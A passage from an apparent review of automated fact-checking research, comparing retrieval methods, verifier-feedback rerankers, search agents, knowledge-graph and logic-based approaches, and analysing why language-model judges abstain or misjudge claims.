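- For contradiction, it takes the top 1,000, splits them into sentences, and keeps only sentences with a phrase of negation, such as "no evidence of". An inference model then labels each remaining sentence, and the system returns the first three that it labels as contradictions.

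The search for contradicting studies retrieves more results because such studies are rarer. Splitting the abstracts also helps because a single contradicting sentence is easy to miss in a long text.

The competition provided no labelled examples, so the researchers developed the system on 188 claims from the scientific dataset SciFact. They scored each claim as 1 divided by the rank of the highest-ranked correct abstract (1 for first place, 0.5 for second), then averaged the scores.

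| Design | Support | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search, no negation filter | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| One search combining BM25 and dense retrieval | 0.859 | 0.385 |
| 25 negated versions of each query, dense retrieval | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Two dense searches with negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Two BM25 searches with negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

With the same filter, dense retrieval did slightly better on contradictions than BM25, though a gap of 0.016 on 64 claims means little. The results therefore don't really support the researchers' conclusion that matching words is a better basis for finding contradictions than dense retrieval, which they blame for the collapse in the third row. Abrishamchian and colleagues found that BM25 separates edited documents better, but this gave it no visible advantage here.

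The third design probably failed because of how it scored the abstracts. In the paper's example, the claim is that "ALDH1 expression is associated with better breast cancer outcomes", and the retriever found an abstract that links ALDH1 to a poor prognosis. The inference model compared the two texts in both directions. It gave a 99% probability of contradiction in one direction and a 100% probability of agreement in the other. Contradiction was the right answer, but averaging the two results cancelled it out.

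This example also points to a weakness of the negation filter, which may discard a sentence that contradicts "better" with "poor" because the sentence lacks a word like "no".

The results in the competition were much lower. Among the eight entries that human assessors examined, the system's precision on contradictions was 5%, the best entry's was 8%, and three entries found no valid contradictions. The competition used about 30 million abstracts instead of SciFact's 5,183, so there were far more irrelevant sentences to reject. Every SciFact claim in the contradiction test also had a known contradiction, while some of the competition's sentences may have had none.

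### Learning from the verdict

A retriever trained to find contradictions can't help with a true claim, and it overlooks evidence that matters only indirectly. The alternative is to train it to find passages that help a verification model judge the claim. *From Relevance to Utility* (2023) describes an early retriever of this kind, trained on feedback from a verification model. All the verification models tested did better with this retriever's evidence than with their original evidence.

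In *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking*, Sriram, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a dense encoder to rerank web passages for claims from AVeriTeC. One of their examples is about whether REGN-COV2, an antibody treatment for COVID-19, contains human fetal tissue. The system searches with the question "How was REGN-COV2 developed?" Many passages discuss the drug, but the useful one explains that its developers used mice.

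They compared several ways of choosing the passages that the encoder should learn to rank highly. The first used the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had selected. In the second, GPT-4 judged whether each passage was relevant. In the third, GPT-4 answered the question from each passage, and they kept the passages whose answers matched the annotators' answer. Their final model, CFR, combined the last two. They tested each version on 200 questions and also had GPT-4 judge whether the top passage was relevant.

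| Training | Top passage relevant | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base encoder | 54% | 54% |
| Ordinary search data (MS MARCO) | 55% | 59% |
| Annotators' evidence | 51% | 53% |
| GPT-4's relevance ratings | 63% | 55% |
| Match with the annotators' answers | 56% | 60% |
| CFR | 62% | 60% |

Surprisingly, training on the evidence people had chosen slightly lowered both scores. Sriram and colleagues say this is probably because that evidence often shares few words with the claim, and because annotators sometimes found it through a person or organisation that neither the claim nor the question mentions. An encoder can't make that connection from the text it is given, as in the example of Mira and Acme.

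CFR improves verdict accuracy by 6 percentage points over the base encoder, but by only 1 point, or two questions out of 200, over the version trained on ordinary search data. The improvement in relevance is larger, but GPT-4 rated relevance for both training and testing, so CFR may partly have learned GPT-4's preferences. CFR also did better than both encoders in a separate test with passages that GPT-4 had written to answer a question only indirectly. It scored 0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 and 0.75.

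### +VeriRel

A more direct approach uses the verification model's probabilities. *+VeriRel* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) illustrates the aim with the claim that "Ibuprofen is frequently used to treat headaches in COVID-19 patients." A statement that ibuprofen can treat headaches closely resembles the claim but doesn't help decide it. A statement that paracetamol is the most common medicine for any COVID-19 symptom counts as evidence, though it doesn't strictly rule the claim out.

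For each claim and document, a verification model gives probabilities for "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". +VeriRel adds the first two, so a document scores well if it seems to settle the claim either way. It then averages this sum with an ordinary relevance score r:

score = 0.5 × [P(supported) + P(refuted)] + 0.5 × r

Suppose the sentence about headaches has a relevance of 0.9 but only a 0.1 chance of settling the claim, while the one about paracetamol has a relevance of 0.6 and a 0.8 chance of settling it. Their scores are 0.5 and 0.7, so the paracetamol sentence moves ahead.

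Running the verification model on every candidate takes a lot of compute, so Deng and colleagues train a small reranker to predict the combined score from the text. They set the target to 1 for documents that annotators had marked as evidence. They trained the reranker only on SciFact and tested it on SciFact, SciFact-Open (an expanded version with 500,000 abstracts), and Check-COVID (claims about the pandemic). The table shows the share of known evidence that appeared in the top three results.

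| Ranking method | SciFact | SciFact-Open | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5, a strong existing reranker | 70.3% | 29.9% | 74.9% |
| monoT5 combined with the verification model | 73.2% | 35.9% | 77.8% |
| Small reranker trained without verdict feedback | 73.2% | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| Small reranker trained with it (+VeriRel) | 75.6% | 28.7% | 80.4% |

The last two rows are the fairest test of the feedback because they differ only in the training signal. Feedback improved results on all three datasets, including a 20-point gain on Check-COVID. On the largest collection, though, +VeriRel did no better than monoT5. The gain appeared there only when the system ran the verification model on each document. The small reranker evidently hadn't learned everything the verification model could detect.

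Better retrieval didn't reliably lead to better verdicts. On Deng and colleagues' reconstruction of SciFact's test set, +VeriRel raised the F1 score from 65.6 to 70.0 with three documents per claim. On the official test set, the score rose from 72.3 to 72.5, and with ten documents there was no difference.

### When the judge is wrong

A retriever trained on feedback from a verification model is also trained on that model's errors. Deng, Wang and Stevenson (2025) warn in *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* of a "vicious feedback loop" in which poor verdicts make retrieval worse, which in turn makes the verdicts worse.

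This could happen because the formula adds the probabilities of "supported" and "refuted" regardless of which is correct, so a document that leads the model to a confident error scores as highly as one that leads it to the truth. For example, a model that takes the study of chloroquine in cell cultures as proof that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 would train the retriever to look for similar studies. Setting the target to 1 for known evidence doesn't prevent this, because the misleading documents keep their high scores.

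The choice of verification model affects what the retriever learns. In *From Relevance to Utility*, a retriever trained with feedback from one model had 78% precision and 79% recall, while one trained with feedback from another had 84% precision and 76% recall.

However, the verification model with the best verdicts doesn't necessarily train the best reranker. Deng and colleagues trained versions of their verification model with different numbers of irrelevant documents. The version trained with 20 per claim had an F1 of 67, while the one trained with five had only 54 because it often detected evidence where there was none. Yet the version trained with five generally produced the better reranker. It missed less of the real evidence, and Deng and colleagues think its less clear-cut scores gave the reranker more information about borderline documents. When training a reranker, some false positives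 may do less harm than missed evidence.

They suggest combining the feedback of several verification models, which, like counting sources, helps only if their mistakes differ.

Even a perfect verification model would give poor feedback on a chain of evidence if it received only one document at a time. The right label for "Mira was born in Alder" alone is "not enough information", so +VeriRel would train the retriever to rank that document low.

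### Rewarding the whole search

The feedback can instead cover every step a system took before its verdict. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a model with 8 billion parameters to decide at each step whether to search, open a page or give a verdict. The search engine stays the same, while the model learns what to search for and when to stop. If finding Mira's name leads to the right search for a birthplace and then to the right verdict, training rewards the whole sequence.

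Wang and colleagues train OpenFC in two stages. In the first, one model checks claims while GPT-5.1 reviews its steps and corrects any that don't follow from the evidence. The researchers keep only the runs that reach the right verdict after more than three searches or page visits, and train OpenFC to imitate them. In the second stage, they train OpenFC with rewards on 7,483 claims that it doesn't yet get right every time. A correct verdict earns 1 point, using few searches earns up to 0.15, and correct formatting earns 0.05. The search bonus shrinks as a run gets longer than the shortest successful one, but runs of three steps or fewer get no bonus, so the bonus doesn't reward stopping immediately.

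OpenFC averaged 70.4% accuracy on six fact-checking datasets, the highest of the methods compared. During these tests, Wang and colleagues blocked professional fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim, so the model had less opportunity to copy an existing verdict.

They acknowledge that rewarding only the verdict gives little information about how the model reached it. Two runs with the same answer earn the same point, even if one found decisive evidence and the other guessed. Half of the claims in the second stage are refuted, so a run that found nothing useful and answered "refuted" would earn that point half the time. Weighting the labels differently, as Wang and colleagues do, may discourage such guesses, but the reward still doesn't depend on whether the retrieved passages justify the verdict.

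## Do knowledge graphs and formal logic recover the missing links?

A retriever that scores passages one at a time has no reason to favour "Mira was born in Alder" when it searches for the claim about Acme's founder. A knowledge graph stores the connections between facts, so a system can follow them instead of comparing texts. Each entry is a triple, made up of a subject, a relation and an object:

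- (Acme, founded by, Mira)
- (Mira, born in, Alder)
- (Alder, located in, France)

The subjects and objects are points in the graph, and each relation is an edge joining two of them. The claim names Acme, so the system starts there and follows the edges to Mira, then Alder, then France. If Alder were in Belgium, the last edge would lead there instead, and the system would refute the claim.

The system still has to choose which edges to follow. If every point had 50 edges, three steps could lead to 125,000 points. The claim's wording helps the system choose, because "founder" and "born" match the relations "founded by" and "born in". A passage about Mira's birthplace matches the claim less closely because it also contains two names that the claim doesn't. In a graph, the system can compare the claim with the relation alone.

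*DARE* (2026) describes a simple first step, in which a system fetches every triple attached to something the claim names and a language model keeps the relevant ones. For the Acme claim, one round would find the first and last triples but miss Mira's birthplace, which is one link further away.

### WKGFC, step by step

*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) presents WKGFC, a system that combines web search with Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers maintain. GPT-4o acts as an agent that selects each next step.

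1. **Linking.** A name-recognition tool picks out the names in the claim, and the system matches each one to its Wikidata entry.
2. **Expanding and pruning.** The system fetches the edges into and out of those entries, and the model keeps the four it considers most relevant to the claim. It then repeats this from the points it has reached, for four steps in all. This can take 16 database queries and 21 calls to the model, including the one for the verdict.
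3. **Deciding whether that is enough.** The agent reads the triples and either gives a verdict, extends the graph by another step or turns to the web.
4. **Searching the web.** The agent writes a query about whatever is missing. BM25 ranks the results, and a language model filters them.
5. **Converting.** The system turns the remaining web sentences into triples and adds them to the graph. It skips facts that are already there and attaches explanatory details as notes.
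6. **Judging.** The model reads the combined evidence and labels the claim supported or refuted. If the agent has used up its steps and is still unsure, a special prompt makes it choose.

Searching the graph before the web matters for claims with a hidden link, because the agent may already have found Mira's name in the graph and can then search the web for it. But converting text into triples can lose details. "The order applies only to primary schools" could easily become (order, applies to, schools), which omits the restriction to primary schools that decides the claim. Notes can preserve such details, but only if the model identifies them as important.

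Gong and colleagues also tuned the agent's prompts on 150 claims from FEVER and HOVER. After each trial run, the agent criticised its own decisions, such as stopping too early, and an optimiser used the criticism to rewrite the prompts.

### How much the graph contributes

WKGFC's balanced accuracy averaged 74.3% over seven datasets. The best competitor, FIRE, which alternates between web search and reasoning, averaged 68.9%, and HerO averaged 66.5%. Four of the datasets require a system to find its own evidence: FEVER, HOVER, AVeriTeC and LIAR-New, a set of recent PolitiFact claims. The other three supply evidence, but WKGFC and FIRE used only evidence from their own searches.

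The 5.4-point lead may be too high, because the paper gives two different scores for the full system on each of two datasets. The system scores 72.8% on HOVER and 81.3% on LIAR-New in the main comparison, but 69.8% and 70.8% in the test of its separate parts. With the lower scores, the average lead shrinks to 3.5 points, and FIRE scores higher on LIAR-New, at 72.8%.

The test of the separate parts shows where the accuracy comes from.

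| Version | FEVER | HOVER | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 72.3% | 56.3% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Web only | 79.6% | 66.2% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Graph and web, no agent | 85.4% | 66.6% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| Graph and agent | 76.5% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| Graph, web and agent, prompts not tuned | 89.1% | 67.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| Full system | 91.9% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 73.2% |

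Web search alone beat the graph alone by 7 to 10 points on every dataset. Adding the graph to web search helped a lot on FEVER, made almost no difference on HOVER and LIAR-New, and lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by 3 points. The HOVER result is the most surprising, because its claims need several linked facts and so should benefit most from a graph.

The full system beat web search alone on all four datasets, but it also had an agent and tuned prompts. Gong and colleagues didn't test an agent that used only the web, so the graph's share of the gain is unknown. On AVeriTeC, whose claims come from real fact-checks, the graph, agent and tuning together added less than a point.

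The test also leaves out the hardest verdicts to give. Gong and colleagues removed claims without verifiable evidence and counted partly true ones as refuted, so the test doesn't penalise a system that can't recognise a half-truth or an unsettled claim.

### When the fact isn't in the graph

Wikidata records many birthplaces, offices and awards, but it may have no matching entry for a claim about last week's protest or the effect of a tax change. Among the claims WKGFC got wrong, the agent had found the graph insufficient and asked for a web search 75% of the time on HOVER and AVeriTeC and 83% on LIAR-New. Gong and colleagues conclude that thin coverage is the main source of the errors. But they don't report how often the agent asked for a web search when its verdict was right, so these figures can't show that thin coverage caused the errors.

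On FEVER, by contrast, in 65% of the errors the agent had given its verdict from the first set of triples without looking further. A graph can appear to contain enough evidence to decide a simple claim when it doesn't.

A missing edge is also hard to interpret. If Wikidata doesn't record that a film won a certain award, the film may not have won, or nobody may have added the award yet. Many graph-based methods assume that the graph contains the evidence, which Gong and colleagues consider unrealistic for fact-checking. *DARE*, for example, has only two verdicts, supported and refuted, so it cannot indicate that the graph lacks the evidence.

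### Building a graph from the documents

Instead of relying on Wikidata, a system can have a language model extract triples from a document collection in advance, an approach researchers call GraphRAG. The system can then use the graph to choose passages and give the judge the original text, so a badly extracted triple may lead to the wrong passage but can't serve as evidence.

HippoRAG, one of the better-known methods, ranks points in the graph with a random walk. The walk starts at the things the query names, follows edges at random and keeps jumping back to the start. The more often it visits a point, the higher that point scores. Suppose the graph holds only the three Acme triples, and at every step the walk has a 50% chance of jumping back, with Acme and France equally likely. In the long run it spends 30% of its time at Acme, 30% at France, and 20% each at Mira and Alder. In a full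 graph these shares would be much smaller, but the birthplaces of millions of other people, far from both Acme and France in the graph, would score close to zero.

Two papers compared graph-based search with plain retrieval. *When to Use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used questions about old novels and medical guidelines. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used standard question sets and also tested agents that search several times. The table gives the score of the best graph method in each case.

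| Questions | Plain retrieval | Best graph method |
|---|---|---|
| Novels, single facts | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| Novels, linked facts | 42.9% | 53.4% |
| Medical, single facts | 64.7% | 66.3% |
| Medical, linked facts | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| Google queries, one search | 46.6% | 48.3% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts), one search | 19.0% | 46.7% |
| Google queries, search agent | 58.3% | 61.2% |
| HotpotQA, search agent | 38.2% | 58.6% |

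In both studies, a graph made little difference when one passage held the answer and helped when the answer depended on several. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Fan and colleagues' plain retriever searched all of Wikipedia, while their graphs covered only the documents supplied with each question. Searching a small collection that already contains the evidence is much easier, so part of the 28-point gap on HotpotQA may come from the smaller collection rather than the graph's edges.

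Xiang and colleagues' gaps of 3 and 11 points are probably more accurate, although their test may favour graphs too. They based the questions on entities and relations extracted from the texts, and the graph methods prepare their data with the same kind of extraction.

Agents partly make up for a missing graph, because each search can use names that the previous one found. The effect depends on the agent and the questions. On HotpotQA, an agent that split the question into parts scored twice as high as the plain retriever, but on MuSiQue, another set of questions about linked facts, the same agent scored 13.3%, below the plain retriever's 21.0%. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) compared several designs on collections that mix text and structured data, and an agent with a few specialised tools did best overall.

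Retrieving more of the evidence didn't always produce better answers. On questions that required linking facts from the novels, HippoRAG found 88% of the necessary evidence, compared with 64% for plain retrieval, but its answers scored lower, at 38.5%. Its successor, HippoRAG2, found only 70% but gave the best answers, and it retrieved far less irrelevant text.

Graphs also take time and money to build. Fan and colleagues measured build times of 0.7 to 1.7 hours and costs of up to $13 per million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Karpukhin and colleagues' 21 million Wikipedia passages would contain nearly 3 billion tokens. At HippoRAG2's rate of $2.85 per million, the graph would cost about $8,000 and take more than 3,000 hours of processing, which a developer could spread over many machines. That is affordable for a fixed collection, but no one can build a graph of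 the open web in time to check a new rumour.

These comparisons used questions, so the results may not carry over to claims. Pavlíček and colleagues test graph-assisted search, among other methods, in an actual fact-checker.

### Translating a claim into a logical form

Graphs work best with a query that has the same structure as their entries. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, therefore translate text before searching. Their aim is to catch false premises, which are false assumptions built into a user's question. A question about whether the last *Lord of the Rings* film was up for the Oscar for directing becomes:

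Nominated(The Return of the King, Academy Award for Best Director)

A logical form puts a relation outside the brackets and the things it connects inside. The system looks for the triple whose vector is closest to the logical form's vector, or uses an algorithm to select a connected part of the graph. GPT-4o-mini then checks whether the retrieved facts conflict with the question. If they do, the system gives the answering model a note that the question contains a false premise.

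The search still depends on similarity, but it compares two short statements with the same layout, so wording and sentence structure have less influence.

Qin and colleagues tested the method on KG-FPQ (questions about films and other art), CREAK (claims that mix facts with common sense), and FEVER. The table shows the F1 scores for detecting false premises or claims.

| Test and search method | No search | Original wording | Logical form for search only | Logical form for search and judging |
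|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-FPQ, closest triple | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| KG-FPQ, connected part of the graph | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| CREAK, closest triple | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| FEVER, closest text | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Logical forms clearly improved the search on CREAK and FEVER. On KG-FPQ, most of the improvement came from showing the logical forms to the judge. Perhaps the judge compares two statements more reliably when both have the same layout, which would help even if the search found nothing new.

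KG-FPQ can't show what happens when a knowledge graph lacks the relevant fact. It makes its false questions by replacing the object in true triples from the graph, so the graph always covers the subject.

In one of the paper's examples, the system was asked whether *The Dark Knight* had won at the 16th Screen Actors Guild Awards. It retrieved a triple recording that the film had received an award at the 81st Academy Awards, and flagged the premise as false. This is correct according to the dataset, but a film can win at both ceremonies, so the triple doesn't contradict the premise. A fact-checker with only that evidence should have answered "not enough information". The system would have needed a complete list of the film's awards to justify its verdict.

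The note about the false premise raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's final answers from 83.8% to 92.4%. A general warning that any question might contain a false premise worked just as well for that model. Qwen2.5's accuracy was 92.4% without either message, fell to 86.7% with the general warning, and rose to 95.2% with the specific note.

### Rules for cause and effect

ProgramFC and LoCal split a claim into steps and reason about them, but neither has fixed rules for what counts as a valid causal link. Rebboud and colleagues wrote such rules. Their example is the claim that taking a vaccine prevented infection, with evidence that the vaccine triggered an immune response that stopped the virus from spreading. The evidence never states that the vaccine prevents infection. A reader infers it from two links:

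vaccine → causes → immune response → prevents → infection

The system first extracts events from the claim and the evidence, along with four types of relation: cause, enable, intend and prevent. It then looks for links between the two sets of events, using either a small language model or a classifier trained on a database of common-sense knowledge. Finally, it applies four rules.

| Rule | Pattern | Verdict |
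|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Claim and evidence have the same relation between matching or linked events | Supported |
| Misalignment | They have opposite relations, such as "causes" and "prevents", between the same events | Refuted |
| Loop | The links between all four events form a consistent chain, with two "prevents" cancelling out | Supported |
| Cherry-picking | Two pieces of evidence have the same relation but different or opposite events | Cherry-picked |

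The cherry-picking rule looks too broad. It matches "smoking causes cancer" and "asbestos causes cancer" because they have the same relation and different subjects, but the two statements don't conflict and citing both isn't selective.

This method also relies on similarity. To decide whether two events match, the system checks whether the similarity of their vectors exceeds 0.54. It treats events as opposites if they are similar but one sounds positive and the other negative. An error at this step can turn alignment into misalignment and reverse the verdict.

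Rebboud and colleagues tested the rules on claims that contain a causal link, 1,759 from AVeriTeC and 1,183 from FEVEROUS, a dataset that uses text and tables from Wikipedia. The system abstains when no rule applies. When abstentions counted as errors, the better version's F1 was 0.29 on AVeriTeC and 0.47 on FEVEROUS. Excluding them raised it to 0.43 and 0.56. Even on 86 pairs selected because the rules should apply to them, F1 was only 0.50.

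Much of the trouble comes from extraction, which sometimes reduces events to a word or two and handles double negatives poorly. The system also fails when a fact linking the claim to the evidence is missing. For example, it couldn't use evidence that non-ionising radiation doesn't cause infertility to refute the claim that 5G does, because it lacked the fact that 5G uses non-ionising radiation. A knowledge graph might supply that link, but the system only compares a claim with evidence that someone has already found.

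Rebboud and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to explain verdicts, and they suggest using it alongside an ordinary verification model. A reader can inspect the chain from vaccine to infection and see which step is wrong, which is harder when given only a label.

### Checking the link between two true statements

Missing causal links also matter within a single claim, such as the claim that Mars rotates more slowly because it has less mass. LOREFACT, Xie and colleagues' dataset of such sentences, also includes the claim that bats use echolocation mainly at night because it involves emitting sounds and interpreting echoes. Both parts of the bat claim are true, but the second doesn't explain the first.

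Their method scores the parts and the link separately, then averages the two scores. The bat sentence gets 1 for content and 0 for logic, so it scores 0.5 overall. Three existing systems that check only the parts all gave it 1. Unlike Rebboud and colleagues' system, this method searches for evidence, but it relies on language models' votes instead of formal rules.

Over the whole dataset, the method gave texts an average score of 59, compared with about 92 for the existing systems. Xie and colleagues call the lower score "more faithful". It is stricter, but the texts deliberately contain faulty links, and any method that often answered "false" would also lower the score. The method also recognised 94% of the links in the 50 PolitiFact statements, far more than any existing system, which is a better sign of faithfulness.

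Judging the links was harder than recognising them. When the method had identified the type correctly, it judged 77% of causal links correctly, but only 68% of links about time and 65% of those with words such as "although". It also missed links that the text only implied. In one sentence, "meanwhile" joined coral bleaching to a fall in fish numbers, and the method treated them as unrelated. In another case, it accepted that seasonal temperature differences would vanish completely if the Earth's axis weren't tilted, when in fact they would shrink but not vanish.

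### Sound logic, misleading claim

Even perfect logical checking would let some misleading claims through, according to Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*. Neurosymbolic systems combine a language model with formal logic. The model typically translates a claim into a formula, and a program checks whether the formula follows from known facts. If it does, the claim is logically sound, and the system accepts it.

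Suppose the only known fact is that tariffs for France will rise by 10%, and someone claims that tariffs will rise by 10% for either France or some other European countries. In logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true, so the claim follows from the known fact. But people who hear "A or B" normally take both to be possible, so they will conclude that other countries may face higher tariffs, which the known fact doesn't support.

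Other valid steps from the same fact cause similar trouble:

| Claim that passes | Why it passes | What readers infer |
|---|---|---|
| If interest rates don't fall, French tariffs will rise. | The second part is true, so the "if" statement is too. | A fall in interest rates would stop the rise. |
| If French tariffs don't rise, French goods will flood the market. | The first part is false, so the statement can't be false. | The rise will prevent a flood of goods. |
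| French tariffs may rise. | Whatever will happen is possible. | They may also not rise. |

These claims resemble half-truths, but they mislead through words such as "or", "if" and "may", whereas a half-truth usually misleads by leaving out a fact.

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion. A language model lists the conclusions that readers would probably draw from the claim, and the logical checker tests whether each one follows from the known facts. The claim's score is the share of conclusions that pass, so three out of four gives 0.75. The system could give less weight to conclusions that the model is unsure about.

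Here the model's tendency to reason like people is useful because it helps predict how they will misread a claim, whereas logic is usually used to correct the model's human-like errors. Chan and colleagues therefore warn against training models to follow formal logic too strictly. Although they don't suggest it, each predicted conclusion could also serve as a search query, which might find evidence that a search using the claim's own words would miss.

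The paper supports its argument with psychological research on how people interpret such statements, but it reports no experiment. It doesn't measure how often real claims mislead in this way or whether claim expansion would catch them. The objection also applies only to claims that a system accepts, because a claim whose literal content contradicts known facts is false whatever readers infer from it.

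Chan and colleagues answer three possible replies, one of which is that a system could keep the logical test and add another requirement. They object that such a system would reject reasonable conclusions that aren't strictly valid. For example, people who read that the US central bank may raise interest rates reasonably conclude that it might not raise them, though this doesn't follow logically.

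Claim expansion seems to have the same problem. If the known fact is that the bank may raise rates and the claim repeats it exactly, the model would probably list "it may not raise them" among the conclusions readers would draw. The logical checker would reject that conclusion and lower the score of a true and harmless claim.

Another reply is that people who want to deceive prefer simple, direct falsehoods to clever uses of "or" and "if". Chan and colleagues answer that automated systems could learn to produce whatever gets past a logical filter. They also point out that official announcements and news reports often contain "or" statements, so a fact-checker will meet them even when nobody is trying to deceive.

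The last reply is to show users each step of the logic and let them decide. Chan and colleagues doubt that many people would read the steps or notice what is misleading about them. Users could ask a language model to do this for them, but the verdict would again depend on whether a model can tell how people will understand the claim.

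## Do fact-checkers fail at finding evidence or at using it?

A fact-checker that wrongly answers "not enough information" may never have found the deciding passage, or may have found it and failed to use it. Both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount, but better search would help only with the first. To tell them apart, Pavlíček and colleagues saved everything their system retrieved and every reply from its judge. They could then trace the annotators' evidence from the document collection to the verdict.

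The experiment used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a follow-up with claims written to trip up fact-checking systems. The system checked each claim against both a small collection of evidence and a full one. The small collections held only evidence that annotators had selected, which was 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and the annotators' own questions and answers for each AVeriTeC claim. The full collections held all of Wikipedia, cut into 20.8 million passages, for FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and an average of 550,000 passages of archived web text for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search succeeds in the small collections, so the errors there must come mostly from steps after the search.

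### Four ways to keep searching

The simplest procedure searches once, with the claim as the query. Pavlíček and colleagues compared it with four that can search again:

- A gate asks the model whether the packet is sufficient. If it isn't, the model names the missing fact and searches for it. A packet that reveals that Mira founded Acme and comes from Alder could prompt a search for Alder's country. The gate allows three searches in all.
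- A question list starts with up to three questions, which the model writes before it has seen any evidence. After searching for each, it writes a follow-up query for any question that is still open.
- A chain of dependent questions puts each answer into the next query, as ProgramFC does, but only after the model has backed up the answer with a quotation from a source.
- An agent chooses its own actions, much like WKGFC's but without the graph. It decides how to search, which passages to read and when to stop, with a limit of six searches.

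All of them ran on Qwen 3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model that was also used as the judge. The table shows accuracy with the small collections, then with the full ones. The number of model calls is for the full collections, except for the chain.

| Procedure | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | about 1 | 81% → 62% | 74% → 57% | 65% → 36% |
| Gate | 2–3 | 81% → 65% | 69% → 56% | 65% → 34% |
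| Question list | 5 | 81% → 63% | 70% → 57% | 64% → 37% |
| Chain | 8–10 | 67% (small only) | 52% (small only) | 45% (small only) |
| Agent | 8–11 | 80% → 66% | 67% → 52% | 65% → 42% |

With the small collections, one hybrid search retrieved all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Further searches could add almost nothing, so the ties in the table are weak evidence about their value. With the gate and the question list, a total of 22 verdicts switched between correct and incorrect, but in 21 of those cases the judge had received exactly the same request as after a single search. The model gave a different answer the second time, although its settings should have prevented this. Differences of a few points in the table may therefore be noise.

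Graph-assisted search also tied, for a similar reason. It gave the judge the same passages as dense retrieval for all 293 claims. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't build a graph of the full collections, where this kind of search might have made a difference.

Only the chain did clearly worse. The model often failed to produce a valid plan or an answer that the program could match to a quotation. The system then counted the whole task as failed, even if the judge later gave a verdict. A larger model might handle the chain better.

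### The Labor Day verdict

Even with the small collections, the system gave 78 wrong verdicts after one search, and in 56 of these cases the packet contained the complete evidence. The most common error was answering "not enough information" when the annotators had marked the claim as supported or refuted. This happened for 34 claims, and the system had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

One claim in FEVER is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge reasoned that the claim was false and marked the sentence as refuting it, but then gave the verdict "supported". Because the judge had marked no passage as supporting the claim, a program that checks its replies changed the verdict to "not enough information".

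That program applies four validation rules:

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of "supported" also needs the judge to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- A verdict of "conflicting evidence" needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides require that verdict.
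- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", the model checks in a separate call whether the evidence establishes who said what, and when.

Any verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information". This accounted for 18 of the 33 abstentions, and the other 15 were the judge's original verdicts.

Five of the 18 followed the Labor Day pattern. In all five, the judge's notes on the passages pointed to the right verdict, so a program that relied on the notes would have corrected the error instead of abstaining.

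The check on reported statements did the most harm, blocking ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. It once reviewed a claim that 35% of Nigeria's revenue "goes to states" because it parsed "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC, the rules together lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% from always answering "refuted". They made almost no difference on the Wikipedia claims.

A fact-checker still has reason to keep such rules, because a reader can't check a verdict with no passage behind it, and the rules corrected five wrong verdicts. But they also made ten right verdicts wrong, and in the final accuracy score those errors looked like excessive caution by the judge.

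When the judge itself abstained, it often wanted an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. A passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film didn't persuade it that the film wasn't horror, which is reasonable, since a film can be both. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced a story to a satirical or fake news site, and the judge objected that this revealed nothing about the event. In another, it had the two counts it needed to work out a percentage but didn't divide them. A hidden link can thus defeat a judge even after the search has found both ends of it. (These explanations are tentative, because the language model Claude proposed the categories and no independent person checked them.)

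Larger judges had the same problems. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical packets to ten models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Each model abstained on 17 to 82 of the 215 claims that had a definite answer, and the smallest model abstained least. Eight of the ten sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own notes. But nobody had checked whether the packets were complete, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

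### What changes with the full collections

With the full collections, the accuracy of a single search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC.

Most of the Wikipedia losses were not a search problem. The search delivered a complete set of evidence for 109 of the 128 Wikipedia claims that have evidence, down from 127, but the system gave the right verdict on 101 of the 128 with either collection. Nearly all the loss fell on the 65 claims labeled "not enough information", where correct verdicts dropped from 49 to 14.

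Those claims had been easy with the small collections, which held nothing on the subject of 39 of them, so the judge had little choice but to abstain. Wikipedia as a whole does have pages on those subjects, and the judge usually treated something on them as proof or disproof, much as a reader might take "Colombian singer" to refute the claim that Shakira is Canadian. The judge had been too cautious with decisive evidence but was now too confident with related text. Some of its verdicts may have been correct, since the annotators could have missed evidence, but Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check them.

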